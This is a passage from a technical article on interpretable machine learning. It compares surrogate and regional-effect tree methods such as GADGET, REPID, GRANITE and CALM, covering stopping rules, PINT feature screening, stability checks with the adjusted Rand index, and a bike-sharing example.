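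To explain why each split was useful, Hu and colleagues also computed the change in each feature's curve as a share of the total change. The hour's curve accounted for over 98% of the change at the first split. At the second, the hour accounted for 53%, the season for 20% and the month for 13%. These shares would be a useful addition to any regional method, because readers can't tell from a rule alone which effects differ between the regions.

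They also point out that the surrogate's predictions jump at the borders between regions. Two working days, one just above the temperature threshold and one just below it, can get noticeably different predictions even where the black box changes smoothly.

Loibl applied the four methods to a black box that calculates the value of annuity insurance. With eight spline leaves each, the methods achieved fidelity (R²) on new data ranging from 0.993 for CTree to 0.997 for SLIM, compared with 0.927 for a single additive model. SLIM's average error was 0.24, but its largest was 4.3. Regulation limits errors for individual customers, so insurers need to know about such large errors, which R² does not reveal.

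*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, comparing 12 surrogate and rule-based methods on 67 real datasets. SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with a numerical outcome. A single linear model beat SLIM on only three, though the linear model was among the best three methods on 14. The test does little to compare the four ways of choosing splits, because MOB and CTree had constants in their leaves and GUIDE often made no split. It does show that leaf models with slopes are worth using when a tree must stay small.

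Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates used the same features as the forest. In simulations with linear effects, the linear model matched the forest's predictions well but used noticeably different features. High fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate shows how the forest makes its predictions, especially when features are correlated and can replace one another.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* combines the two objectives in a model called CALM. It uses GADGET's measure of heterogeneity to find candidate regions with a separate tree for each feature, then keeps only the trees that help to reproduce a black box. CALM fits the final curves to the real outcomes, so it replaces the black box as a predictor rather than explaining it. With separate trees, ten features with two curves each can combine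 into 1,024 different additive models, while a shared tree with one split gives only two. On 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than an additive model without interactions, and it needed about eight extra curves. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from CALM's curves than from heatmaps of feature pairs.

### Letting the user choose the regions

All these trees split on features selected by an algorithm, which may not be the ones a user wants to know about. MUSE, the method in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), lets the user choose the features. It explains classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number, with rules on two levels. An outer rule defines a region, such as "smokes and does not exercise", and the inner rules give the category that the black box predicts for people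 in that region. A doctor who wants to compare smokers with non-smokers can require the outer rules to use smoking.

MUSE builds its rules from conditions common in the data. It scores a set of rules higher when the rules are short, agree with the black box, cover more observations, and overlap little. In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules and five regions. Finding the best set would take too much computation, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score. For a neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE matched about 80% of the predictions with an average of ten conditions per rule. The other methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well.

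Lakkaraju and colleagues gave 33 people an explanation of this network from one of three methods and asked each person five questions about it. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE explanations whose outer rules matched each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, regions matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 |
| MUSE, regions chosen by the method | 94.5% | 160 |
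| Interpretable decision sets (unordered rules) | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian decision lists (ordered rules) | 83.7% | 369 |

With about 11 people per group, the difference between 98.3% and 94.5% is only about two answers. The difference in time is more convincing. However, the researchers had already picked the relevant features for the faster group, and a real user would have to know which ones to ask for. They also marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network, so a participant could get full marks by correctly reading a rule that misdescribed the network.

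## Deciding which features may split and when to stop

A tree with too few regions still averages opposite effects, while one with too many separates some observations whose explanations differ only because of chance irregularities in the sample or the fitted model. A reader may mistake the resulting groups for real subgroups.

Small groups are the most likely to be split by chance, because dividing n observations in two at random removes, on average, 1/(n − 1) of their risk. That is about 0.2% for 500 observations and 5% for 20. A search picks the best of many thresholds, so in a group of 20 it will often find a split that removes far more than 5% even when there is no interaction.

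The simplest controls are a minimum group size and a maximum depth. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth between 3 and 6 for GADGET, which allows up to 8 regions at depth 3 and 64 at depth 6. Few people will read 64 sets of curves, so 3 seems the better starting point. In their experiments with REPID and GADGET, they set the minimum group size between 10 and 100 observations.

### Comparing each split with the one before

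Neither limit takes account of how useful a split is. REPID and GADGET therefore add a parameter γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. The importance of a split is the share of the initial risk that it removes. A region may be split again only if

importance of the new split ≥ γ · importance of the split that created the region

The simulation in which the slope of x2 is 8, 16, −8 or 0 shows how strict this can be. REPID's first split, on x3, had an importance of 0.835. The next two, both on x1, had importances of 0.074 and 0.066.

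| γ | Required importance | Split with 0.074 | Split with 0.066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.042 | accepted | accepted |
| 0.08 | 0.067 | accepted | rejected |
| 0.10 | 0.084 | rejected | rejected |
| 0.20 | 0.167 | rejected | rejected |

For GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.1 and 0.25. Any value in that range would prevent both splits on x1, although both are correct. One region would then average slopes of 8 and 16, the other would average slopes of −8 and 0, and the R² would be 83.5% instead of 97.5%.

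The rule is this strict because it applies to each of the two splits separately. Together they remove 14% of the risk, but each affects only about half the observations. Each split further down the tree affects an even smaller share of the data.

In the REPID paper, Herbinger and colleagues compared γ values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on the simulation with ten features, five of which interacted with x2. The results for 0.10 and 0.15 were similar, but 0.20 made the weaker interactions harder to detect. Smaller values also gave more consistent importance scores over 30 repetitions, but produced more regions.

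### When a weak split hides a strong one

A more serious failure occurs when an interaction becomes visible only after a split that removes almost nothing. Suppose the slope of x1 depends on x2 and x3 as follows, with a quarter of the observations in each cell.

| | x3 at most 0 | x3 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 at most 0 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| x2 above 0 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The average slope is 0. Splitting on x3 first removes no risk, because the slopes still average 0 on both sides. Splitting on x2 first gives averages of −0.5 and 0.5 and removes 2.7% of the risk. But once the data are split on x2, splitting each half on x3 removes the rest, 48.6% per split.

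The published rule gives no baseline for the first split. Herbinger and colleagues warn that a high γ can prevent this split, so presumably the split must remove at least a share γ of the initial risk. With γ = 0.1, the search would then stop before splitting and produce a flat curve for x1, even though every observation has a slope of at least 2.5, up or down.

The same thing can happen lower in the tree, where the rule is unambiguous. Suppose a fourth feature, x4, adds 3 to the slope for half the observations and subtracts 3 for the others. The first split is then on x4 and removes 49% of the risk. In each half, the split on x2 would remove only 0.7%, below the required 4.9%. The tree stops with half the risk remaining, even though two more levels would have removed all of it.

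### Pruning

GRANITE's pruning avoids this problem, because it removes splits only after the tree has grown. With a penalty α (alpha) for each region, the quantity to minimise is

remaining risk + α · number of regions

*GRANITE* uses α = 0.05 by default. If we measure risk as a share of its initial value, the penalized risk in the example without x4 is 1.05 with one region, 1.07 with two and 0.20 with four. Pruning works from the bottom up, so it compares the four regions with the undivided data and keeps the four regions. It would also keep both of REPID's splits on x1, since each removes more than 5% of the initial risk.

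A fixed penalty also protects well against chance splits in small groups. A region with 20 of 500 observations typically holds about 4% of the initial risk, so no split inside it can offset a penalty of 5%. This is only true if the risk weights every observation equally, and GRANITE's published objective, taken literally, does not.

The choice of α still matters. For boosted trees on the bike data, going from two regions to four removes 18 percentage points of the disagreement between ICE and PD, or 9 points per extra region, while going from four to eight removes only 2 points per extra region. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore prune most of the third level, while 0.01, the value *GRANITE* used for these figures, would keep much of it. The paper's plot of this comparison uses the default penalty and has three regions.

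### Gradual changes have no natural number of regions

In the running example, the slope of x1 changes abruptly at x3 = 0, so any sensible stopping rule would stop after one split, leaving two regions.

The model f = x1·x2, with x2 spread evenly between −1 and 1, is different. The slope of x1 is equal to x2, so it takes every value in that range. The variance of an evenly spread feature is the squared width of its range divided by 12, which gives 4/12, or 1/3, before any split. Cutting the range of x2 into K equal parts makes each part K times narrower, so

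share of risk remaining = 1/K²

Two regions leave 25% of the heterogeneity in the effect of x1, four leave 6.25%, and eight leave 1.6%, so no value of K stands out.

The number of regions then depends on the stopping rule. The first split removes 75% of the risk, and the next two remove 9.4% each. At every level after the first, each split removes one eighth as much as a split one level above. The table shows what different rules would do with 1,000 observations if x1 is the only feature of interest.

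| Stopping rule | Regions | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.15 | 2 | 25% |
| α = 0.05 | 4 | 6.25% |
| α = 0.01 | 8 | 1.6% |
| γ = 0.10, at least 40 observations per region | 16 | 0.4% |

A small change in γ has a large effect, as with SLIM's similar rule. Pruning is less sensitive to its setting, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The choice of γ can matter less when there are several gradual interactions. Herbinger and colleagues found hardly any difference between values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in a simulation where the slope of x2 varied smoothly with x3, x4 and x5. By the formula, the second split, on x4, removes about a quarter as much risk as the first, so it passes at all three values.

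Herbinger and colleagues advise a γ between 0.1 and 0.2 for abrupt interactions and warn against small values for smooth ones. An analyst therefore has to know which kind the model contains. The ICE curves often show this, since abrupt interactions produce separate bundles of curves and smooth ones produce a fan. If the interaction is smooth, the analyst can report the remaining risk next to the number of regions, or keep the pair of features together and plot it as a surface, as GRANITE allows.

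### PINT: choosing the features

GADGET also needs to know which features to explain and which to split on. Using all of them takes more computation and invites false interactions. If x2 and x3 are nearly identical, a model may learn part of an interaction between x1 and x2 as one between x1 and x3. Herbinger and colleagues developed PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) to select the features beforehand:

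1. Compute the risk of every feature in the fitted model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the observations and leave the features as they are.
3. Train the same kind of model on the shuffled data, and compute the risk of every feature in this new model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 100 or 200 times.
5. Keep a feature if its real risk exceeds a chosen quantile of its shuffled risks, usually the 95%.

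With 100 repetitions, the real risk must exceed the 96th smallest shuffled risk. The selected features then serve as both S and Z.

Shuffling the outcome destroys its relationship with every feature but preserves the correlations among the features, so any risk measured in the new models must come from noise and the distribution of the features. Shuffling one feature instead would also break its correlations with the others, and would require a separate set of refits for each feature. PINT needs only one set, but it requires the training data and the learning algorithm, which someone examining another organisation's black box may not have.

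### Why PINT is not a formal test

A formal test of "this feature has no interactions" must control its error rate in every situation where that statement is true. There are infinitely many, including all those where the features have strong separate effects. PINT simulates only the one in which no feature has any effect, so Herbinger and colleagues call it a detection procedure. Friedman and Popescu's method for the H-statistic comes closer to the right comparison because it keeps the separate effects and shuffles only the errors of a model without interactions.

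PINT's false-positive rate still has an upper limit. For a feature without interactions in the true relationship, Herbinger and colleagues proved that

probability of keeping the feature ≤ α + ε

Here α is not the pruning penalty but the chosen error level, usually 5%. The probability that the risk exceeds a threshold t may be higher on real data than on shuffled data, and ε is the largest such difference over all t. If the learning algorithm is no more likely to find a false interaction in real data than in shuffled data, ε is zero and the error rate is controlled. This condition is often plausible, because real effects give the algorithm something better to fit.

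PINT fails when a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one. Herbinger and colleagues constructed a case in which the outcome depends on x1·exp(x2) and x3 is almost exactly exp(x2). The simpler product x1·x3 is then an excellent substitute for the true term, and PINT kept x3 more than 5% of the time. Keeping x3 is an error about the process that produced the data, but I would hesitate to call it an error about the model, which probably does use x3.

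A second theorem shows that the probability of missing an interaction approaches zero as the sample grows, if the algorithm learns to predict a constant from shuffled data and captures at least part of the interaction from real data.

### False positives and power

Herbinger and colleagues measured both kinds of error by simulating 500 observations of four independent features. The outcome was β·x1·x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They fitted a support vector machine, a flexible model that predicts from similarity to training observations, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each of 13 values of β from 0 to 3.

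When β = 0, no feature affects the outcome, and PINT kept each feature in about 5% of the runs, as intended. As β increased, its power, the share of runs in which it kept x1 and x2, approached 100%. The false-positive rate for x3 and x4 fell to zero because the model relied mainly on x1 and x2.

Correlation made the interaction harder to detect. When the separate effects were linear, the false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, even with a correlation of about 0.9 between x2 and x3. With curved effects and the same correlation, the rate exceeded 5%, and the excess was particularly large for PD when the interaction was strong. Extrapolation probably explains this. ALE detected weak interactions less often than PD or Shapley values.

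### Does PINT improve the regions?

Another simulation tested whether selecting features first leads to better trees. The outcome was x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2, and x3 was x2 plus a little noise, so the two correlated at about 0.9. A fourth feature had no effect on the outcome. Herbinger and colleagues drew 300 or 500 observations, fitted a support vector machine, and ran GADGET with and without PINT, 30 times for each sample size.

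PINT always dropped x3 and x4, and it kept x1 and x2 except in a few cases with ALE. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x3 for both sample sizes and all three kinds of local explanation, and sometimes on x4. With PINT, it split only on x1 and x2. The false splits removed more risk in the smaller samples.

The effect on tree size was modest. The table gives the median number of regions, with the largest number in brackets.

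| Local explanation | 300, without PINT | 300, with PINT | 500, without PINT | 500, with PINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE derivatives | 7.5 (10) | 7 (10) | 7 (10) | 6.5 (11) |
| Centred ICE curves | 4 (7) | 3 (5) | 4 (7) | 4 (5) |
| Shapley values, recalculated | 5 (11) | 4.5 (11) | 5 (11) | 5 (9) |

The median number of regions never fell by more than one. With ALE and PINT, at least one run at each sample size ended with no split, probably because PINT had wrongly dropped x1 or x2. The main benefit is that the rules identify x2, not its near copy x3, as the source of the interaction.

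PINT can also shorten an analysis with many features. For a random forest that classifies 4,601 e-mails as spam or not, Herbinger and colleagues started with 57 features. They ranked these by risk and discarded those whose ICE curves were almost parallel, which left 30. PINT with 200 repetitions reduced them to 12. GADGET then found five regions that removed 67% of the risk of those 12 features.

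The results for the bike data suggest caution about the features PINT drops. Hour and type of day were highly significant, while the other eight features all had p-values close to 1. In a well-calibrated test, the p-values of features without interactions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled risks at least as large as the real one, so values near 1 mean that the shuffled models contained more heterogeneity than the real one for these features. This is probably because a forest trained on shuffled rental counts fits noise with many random interactions.

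A weak but real interaction could easily stay below such a high threshold. PINT's negative result for temperature is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and splitting on temperature did make the effect of the hour more uniform. If PINT has dropped a feature, Herbinger and colleagues accept domain knowledge as a reason to add it to Z. The analyst can then check how much risk the splits on that feature remove.

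## Testing whether the regions are stable

Even if a tree satisfies every stopping rule, four kinds of change can move the borders of its regions the next time someone grows it.

- **A new data sample.** The tree groups different observations, although the model is the same.
- **A refitted model.** The new model may have learned different interactions.
- **A different random seed in the explanation.** Approximate Shapley values depend on randomly chosen orders of the features, LIME depends on randomly chosen points, and *GRANITE* finds its regions from a subsample of the data.
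- **A different setting.** The analyst may choose another grid for the ICE curves, another stopping rule or another number of clusters.

Stability tests are more useful when they change one thing at a time, because users need different kinds of stability. A bank that uses a single credit model needs regions that describe that model, so it can ignore what a refitted model would do. A researcher studying the process behind the data also needs the regions to survive refitting.

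### A tie at the first split

Greedy trees are unstable because each split determines which observations the later splits divide. If two candidates for the first split are almost equally good, a few observations can determine which one is chosen, which changes the splits below it.

Suppose the slope of x1 rises by 2 when x3 is positive and by another 2 when x4 is positive. The features x3 and x4 are independent, and each is positive for half the observations.

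| | x4 at most 0 | x4 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 at most 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x3 above 0 | 2 | 4 |

The average slope is 2 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. Splitting on x3 puts slopes of 0 and 2 in one group and slopes of 2 and 4 in the other. The variance within each group is 1, so the split removes 50% of the heterogeneity. Splitting on x4 also removes 50%. About half of all samples will therefore produce a tree that splits on x3 first, and the other half will produce one that splits on x4 first.

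An analyst who stops after one split will report that the effect of x1 depends on x3, or that it depends on x4, when it depends on both. Adding a second level makes the regions more stable in this example, because the first tree then splits both halves on x4, the second splits both halves on x3, and they end up with the same four groups. Each of these later splits removes 25% of the initial heterogeneity, half as much as the first, so the usual values of γ allow them.

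### Comparing the groups

The two trees look different when written out, so they have to be compared by the groups they produce. Loibl chose the Rand index, the share of pairs of observations that both trees keep together or both separate, because it ignores the order of the splits. If two trees sort the same evaluation data into the same groups, their rules are equivalent on that data.

Unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs, however. Two unrelated partitions into two equal groups agree on half of them. With 14 equal groups, roughly the number of leaves that surrogate trees needed for a gradual interaction, the figure is 87%, because both partitions separate most pairs anyway. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) uses to compare estimated subgroups with true ones, corrects for this:

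ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The expected value is the average over random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose the tied example has 400 observations, 100 in each cell of the table, and therefore 79,800 pairs. One tree splits only on x3 and the other only on x4. Both trees keep together the 19,800 pairs from the same cell and separate the 20,000 pairs from diagonally opposite cells. The Rand index is therefore 39,800/79,800, or 0.499. The value expected by chance is 0.500, so the ARI is about 0. If both trees have two levels, the ARI is 1. If one has two levels and the other stopped after one, it is 0.5.

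For two groups of equal size, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of observations that change groups. The ARI can therefore fall well below 1 even when few observations change groups. It is 0.96 if 1% of them do, 0.81 if 5% do and 0.64 if 10% do.

A low ARI can be harmless. Splitting each of two equal regions into ten equal parts gives an ARI of only 0.1 between the old and new partitions, although every observation may keep the same explanation. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO method, for example, ranked the features about as well with 20 clusters as with 2. It's therefore worth measuring how much each observation's regional explanation changes between runs, as well as how much the groups change.

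### Why refitting matters more than resampling

Exact ties are rare, so suppose that x3 raises the slope by 2.1 and x4 by 2. If a model has learned these values exactly, splitting on x3 removes 10% more heterogeneity than splitting on x4. With 500 observations, new samples will almost never reverse this order, because they differ only in how the observations are spread over the four cells, which has little effect on the comparison.

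Refitting the model, however, can change the tree's first split. If x1 varies evenly between −1 and 1 and the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, a linear model with the correct terms estimates each of the two increases with a standard error of about 0.15. In about a third of the refits, x4 will appear to have the larger increase, and the tree will split on x4 first.

An analyst who resamples the rows but keeps the same model would find the regions almost perfectly stable here. That result is correct for that model, but training the same kind of model on new data has a good chance of producing a different tree.

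There is evidence that real models behave this way. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that ensembles, which average the predictions of many models, gave the most stable predictions for individual patients. But the models inside them differed in which features were most important. On data from the Framingham heart study, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model by Shapley values, but ranked lower in others and at the bottom in some.

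*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* found two groups of fitted models whose accuracy differed by about 0.2 percentage points but whose explanations included different genes. Over the full range of settings for regularisation (a penalty on complexity), 32% of fits belonged to one group and 68% to the other. A researcher who searches a different range could easily report the other set of genes. Correlated genes are the likely cause, since duplicating a single informative signal in simulated data was enough to produce several explanations.

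The result is more encouraging in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), where three classifiers seemed to agree on two subgroups within one class of simulated data. But the evidence is weak, because the paper clustered the Shapley values of only one classifier, applied those labels to the other two, and judged the agreement from plots. Clustering each classifier's values separately and computing the ARI between the resulting clusterings would have been a stricter test.

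### GADGET with correlated features

The experiment in which GADGET made wrong first splits on a neural network's ICE curves also tested ALE and Shapley values. Herbinger and colleagues changed the running example by making x1 a mixture of x3 and an independent feature, with correlations of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 between x1 and x3. For each correlation, they drew 1,000 observations, fitted a neural network and an additive model with the correct terms, and ran GADGET with all three kinds of local explanation. They repeated this 30 times. All three features were in both S and Z, and γ was 0.2.

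At correlations up to 0.7, GADGET split only on x3 in every run, whatever the model or explanation. The next table gives the results for a correlation of 0.9. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest thresholds over the runs.

| Model | Local explanation | First split on x3 | Range of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | ALE derivatives | 100% | 0.10 |
| Neural network | Shapley values | 97% | 0.15 |
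| Neural network | Centred ICE curves (PD) | 70% | 0.19 |
| Additive model | ALE derivatives | 100% | 0.11 |
| Additive model | Shapley values | 100% | 0.12 |
| Additive model | Centred ICE curves (PD) | 97% | 0.11 |

Every run used new data and a new model, so the results in the table vary because of both. But within a run, all three explanations described the same network, so the difference between 70% and 100% must come from the choice of explanation, and extrapolation is the obvious reason.

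Thirty runs are enough to show that PD does worse than ALE, but not to distinguish 97% from 100%, a difference of one run. A method that splits correctly in all 30 runs could still have a true rate of 88%.

The spread of the thresholds matters less than the choice of feature. x3 runs from −1 to 1, so the two most different thresholds, which are 0.19 apart, put 9.5% of the observations in different regions, giving an ARI of about 0.66. Most pairs of runs would agree more closely. The number of regions also varied, since with the neural network GADGET made an unnecessary second split in seven runs with Shapley values and in one with PD.

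As with Grömping's forests, the network's accuracy did not reveal the problem. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.104 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the noise variance of 0.09 and lower than its error of 0.152 without correlation.

### REPID across four kinds of model

The REPID paper tests the trees on its simulation with ten features, five of which interact with x2. Herbinger and colleagues drew 2,000 observations 30 times, fitted four kinds of model each time, and recorded the first three levels of every tree. The table shows how often REPID used the most common feature at each level, with a range where the share differed between nodes of the same level.

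| Model | Level 1: x4 | Level 2: x8 | Level 3: x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with the correct terms | 100% | 100% | 93–100% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 63–93% |
| Random forest | 100% | 70–100% | 70% or more |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 63–77% | 63–77% |

The first split never changed. Splits at the lower levels hardly varied for the additive model but varied considerably for the others. Herbinger and colleagues point out that these other models may have learned different interactions in different runs, in which case different regions would be correct. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the data and the model changed together. Rerunning REPID on new samples with each model held fixed would have shown whether the regions varied because the models did.

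Comparing the groups would also have been useful. With boosted trees, REPID sometimes used x3 on the second level instead of x8. If only the order of the splits had changed, as in the tied example, x8 should have followed on the third level. The published shares are consistent with x8 following in about 30% of these cases and x1 in the rest. So many of these trees had different groups by the third level.

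The thresholds became less precise further down the tree. Their standard deviation was 0.01 to 0.07 for x4 on the first level, 0.09 to 0.15 for x8 on the second, and 0.13 to 0.23 for x3 on the third. This is partly because the groups are smaller and partly because of the kind of interaction. In the formula, x4 and x1 switch an effect on abruptly at 0, while x8 and x3 change an effect gradually. When REPID split the boosted trees' curves on x1 on the third level, the thresholds varied by only 0.06 to 0.10. A gradual interaction has no true threshold, so we should expect the estimated thresholds to vary.

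### Stability on real data

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports the broadest test on real data. It refits CALM on five overlapping subsets of each of 24 datasets, each subset containing 80% of the rows, and compares the resulting trees for all 376 features.

For 77% of the features, either all five refits split the feature's effect or none did. For 71%, all five produced the same whole tree. At least four of the five refits matched on these two measures for 90% and 81% of the features, respectively. Refitting on bootstrap samples, which draw rows at random with replacement, lowered the shares by one to three percentage points. Where the same rule appeared in at least three of the five refits, its threshold typically moved by only 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

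These figures are good, but they overstate how stable the regions are. Trees count as agreeing when they all leave a feature unsplit, and CALM leaves most features unsplit. Its average number of interactions per dataset implies that a typical fit splits at most about 43% of the features. Many of the agreements must therefore concern features with no regions, and the trees probably agree less often on features that do have them. Any two of the five parts also share three quarters of their rows, which makes agreement more likely.

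Studies that cluster Shapley values often use less demanding stability checks. *Revealing intra-group immunotherapy response heterogeneity in metastatic urothelial carcinoma* grouped 298 cancer patients by the Shapley values of 182 genes, then rechecked the groups' response to treatment in random subsamples of 90% of the patients. Two such subsamples share about 90% of their patients, so similar results are almost guaranteed. Similar response rates also don't show that the same patients stay grouped together.

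*Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, used a better design. It resampled the patients 1,000 times and computed a Jaccard coefficient for each cluster, which is the number of patients in both the original cluster and its closest match, divided by the number in either. Scoring each cluster separately can show that one is stable and another is not, while a single ARI can't show this. The study also clustered the patients by the raw values of age and migraine severity and compared the two partitions, since the Shapley values would have added nothing if the partitions had been the same.

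### A checking procedure

An analyst can combine the best parts of these tests as follows.

1. Set aside a few hundred observations or more for evaluation. Neither the model nor the trees may use them.
2. Keep the model fixed, resample the remaining observations, and grow a new tree each time.
3. Refit the model on each resample with the same training procedure, recompute the local explanations, and grow the trees again.
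4. Return to the original data and model, and change only the random seed of the explanation. Then change only the grid, the type of explanation or the stopping rule.
5. Sort the evaluation observations into the regions of every tree and compute the ARI for each pair of trees, separately for steps 2, 3 and 4.
6. Record the split features, the thresholds and the number of regions.
7. Measure the heterogeneity that remains among the evaluation observations.

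Step 2 takes very little computation with ICE curves, because the analyst can compute them once and reuse them for a hundred trees. Step 3 requires retraining the model many times, so the analyst may have to settle for 20 or 30 refits.

The evaluation data make the comparison fair, since bootstrap samples contain different observations. Loibl simulated 50,000 extra observations for this purpose and compared the trees on random subsets of 1,000. For most analyses, comparing all the trees seems better than comparing only those with the same number of leaves, because readers will notice the instability of a tree that sometimes has two regions and sometimes eight.

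In step 7, the analyst computes the local explanations of the evaluation observations and measures their squared distance from the curves of the regions they fall into. The held-out R² is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to their squared distance from the global curve. If it is much lower than the R² on the data used to grow the tree, some of the splits probably reflect chance.

*GRANITE*'s results for the bike data varied across its five seeds, some more than others. After three levels of splits, the remaining disagreement between ICE and PD for boosted trees had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. For conditional and marginal permutation importance with a random forest, the standard deviation was 3.8 points, although the average disagreement was only 5%.

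However, this figure can stay the same across samples even when the regions change. In the tied example, the first split leaves 50% of the heterogeneity in every sample, whichever feature the tree uses. Step 5 tests whether another run would find the same regions, and step 7 tests whether the regions work on new observations.

### What the failures suggest

| What happens | Likely reason | What to do |
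|---|---|---|
| The first split alternates, but the final groups agree | A tie between two real interactions | Report the groups and ignore the order of the splits |
| The first split alternates, and the groups nearly agree at every level | Two features carry almost the same information | Name both features in the rule |
| The features stay the same, but the thresholds move | A gradual interaction, or few observations near the border | Give a range for the border, or plot the two features as a surface |
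| The upper levels are stable and the lower ones are not | Too few observations in the small regions | Prune the lower levels |
| The regions are stable until the model is refitted | The models learn different interactions | Limit the conclusions to the one model, or collect more data |
| The regions change with the seed alone | Too few random draws in the explanation | Increase the number of draws |
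| ICE curves and ALE give different regions | Extrapolation, or an interaction that ALE misses because the features are correlated | Check where the observations lie before trusting either |
| R² is high on the original data and low on the evaluation data | Splits that fit chance patterns | Use a stricter stopping rule or fewer split features |

Near-copies among the features deserve the most attention, because the ARI can be high even when the trees split on different features. If x2 has the same sign as x3 in 90% of the observations, a tree that splits on x2 and one that splits on x3 have an ARI of 0.64, and the ARI approaches 1 as the copy gets closer. The groups are then stable even though the rule that defines them changes, as with sex and title on the Titanic. Step 6 is therefore necessary even when step 5 goes well. Screening the features with PINT first can remove some of these copies.

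Clusters can also be stable without being well separated. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), which groups online learners by behaviour, found that its clusters overlapped but came back almost unchanged in bootstrap samples. Other choices of features gave better-separated clusters by merging most of the interesting groups into one, so choosing by separation alone would have produced a less informative result.

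### Combining many runs

If runs disagree, the analyst can combine them. One way is to cluster the observations by how often they fall in the same region, as *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* did with its cars.

The tied example shows why this can work. Suppose every tree splits only once, half of them on x3 and half on x4. Two observations from the same cell of the table are together in all the trees, two from neighbouring cells are together in half of them, and two from opposite cells are never together. Grouping the pairs that are together in more than half of the trees recovers all four cells, although each tree finds only two groups.

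*Explainable cluster analysis* (2026) tested a related method, bagging, which combines clusterings of many resampled versions of the data. On one dataset, k-means had an average ARI of 0.62 over 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Hierarchical clustering, the kind that VINE uses, scored 0.69, and three versions of bagging scored between 0.72 and 0.81. Hierarchical clustering gave the same score every time because it involves no randomness, yet it was less accurate than bagging, so identical results across runs don't guarantee accuracy.

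Combining runs has two drawbacks. The combined groups no longer come with rules, so they are as hard to describe as any other clusters. And if the runs include refitted models, the result averages over models that may behave differently. Someone who has to explain one particular model's decisions should combine only runs that used that model.

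## Carrying out and reading an analysis of real data

The bike data suits a complete analysis because several methods have already found regions in it. The figures below come mainly from the documentation of Effector, a Python library for regional effects that reached version 0.6.0 in October 2026. Older pages use a neural network instead of boosted trees, so they also show how the results change with the model.

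### The model and its accuracy

The data covers 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012. Rentals average 189 an hour, with a standard deviation of 181. Eleven features describe the date, the hour, the type of day and the weather.

The current example fits boosted trees with an R² of 0.960. However, the library calculates this on 5,000 of the training rows, so it doesn't show how well the trees predict rentals in new hours. Effector's *Bike-Sharing Dataset*, an older notebook, sets aside a fifth of the rows to test its neural network. The typical error on those rows is about 50 rentals an hour, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.92.

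Even that figure is probably optimistic. The notebook shuffles individual hours before splitting the data, so the network may have trained on 3 pm and 5 pm of a day whose 4 pm is in the test set. Holding out whole weeks would be a stricter test.

### The global curve for the hour

Effector's *What are global and regional effects* describes the network's PD curve for the hour. Predicted rentals are low and nearly constant until 6 am, pass the average at about 7 am, and peak at about 8:30 am. They fall back to the average by 9:30 am, rise slowly until 3 pm, and then rise steeply to the day's maximum at 5 pm. They then decline, passing the average again at about 7 pm.

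The times are approximate. The hour feature contains only whole numbers, so a peak at 8:30 lies at a value that never occurs in the data. Other pages by the same developers put the morning peak at 7:30 or 8:00.

This curve has commuting peaks, which would be unusual on a Sunday. The ICE curves around it form two bundles, one with the commuting peaks and one with a single peak around midday. For the boosted trees, Effector gives the hour a heterogeneity score of 0.47.

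The model predicts standardised rentals, so one unit of its output is one standard deviation, or 181 rentals. The score appears to be the square root of the mean squared distance between the centred ICE curves and their average. In the running example, that mean squared distance is 3 for x1, and the library printed 1.74, which is close to the square root of 3. If the score is this square root, 0.47 means that individual curves are typically about 85 rentals away from the average curve. The older notebook prints 0.24 for a similar network, which looks like the same quantity without the square root.

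### Splitting on the type of day

The library then searches for regions in which the hour has a more uniform effect. These are the results for the boosted trees:

| Region | Hours in the sample | Heterogeneity score |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 5,000 | 0.47 |
| Days off | 1,545 | 0.33 |
| Working days | 3,455 | 0.34 |
| Days off, colder | 778 | 0.22 |
| Days off, warmer | 767 | 0.26 |
| Working days in 2011 | 1,720 | 0.23 |
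| Working days in 2012 | 1,735 | 0.31 |

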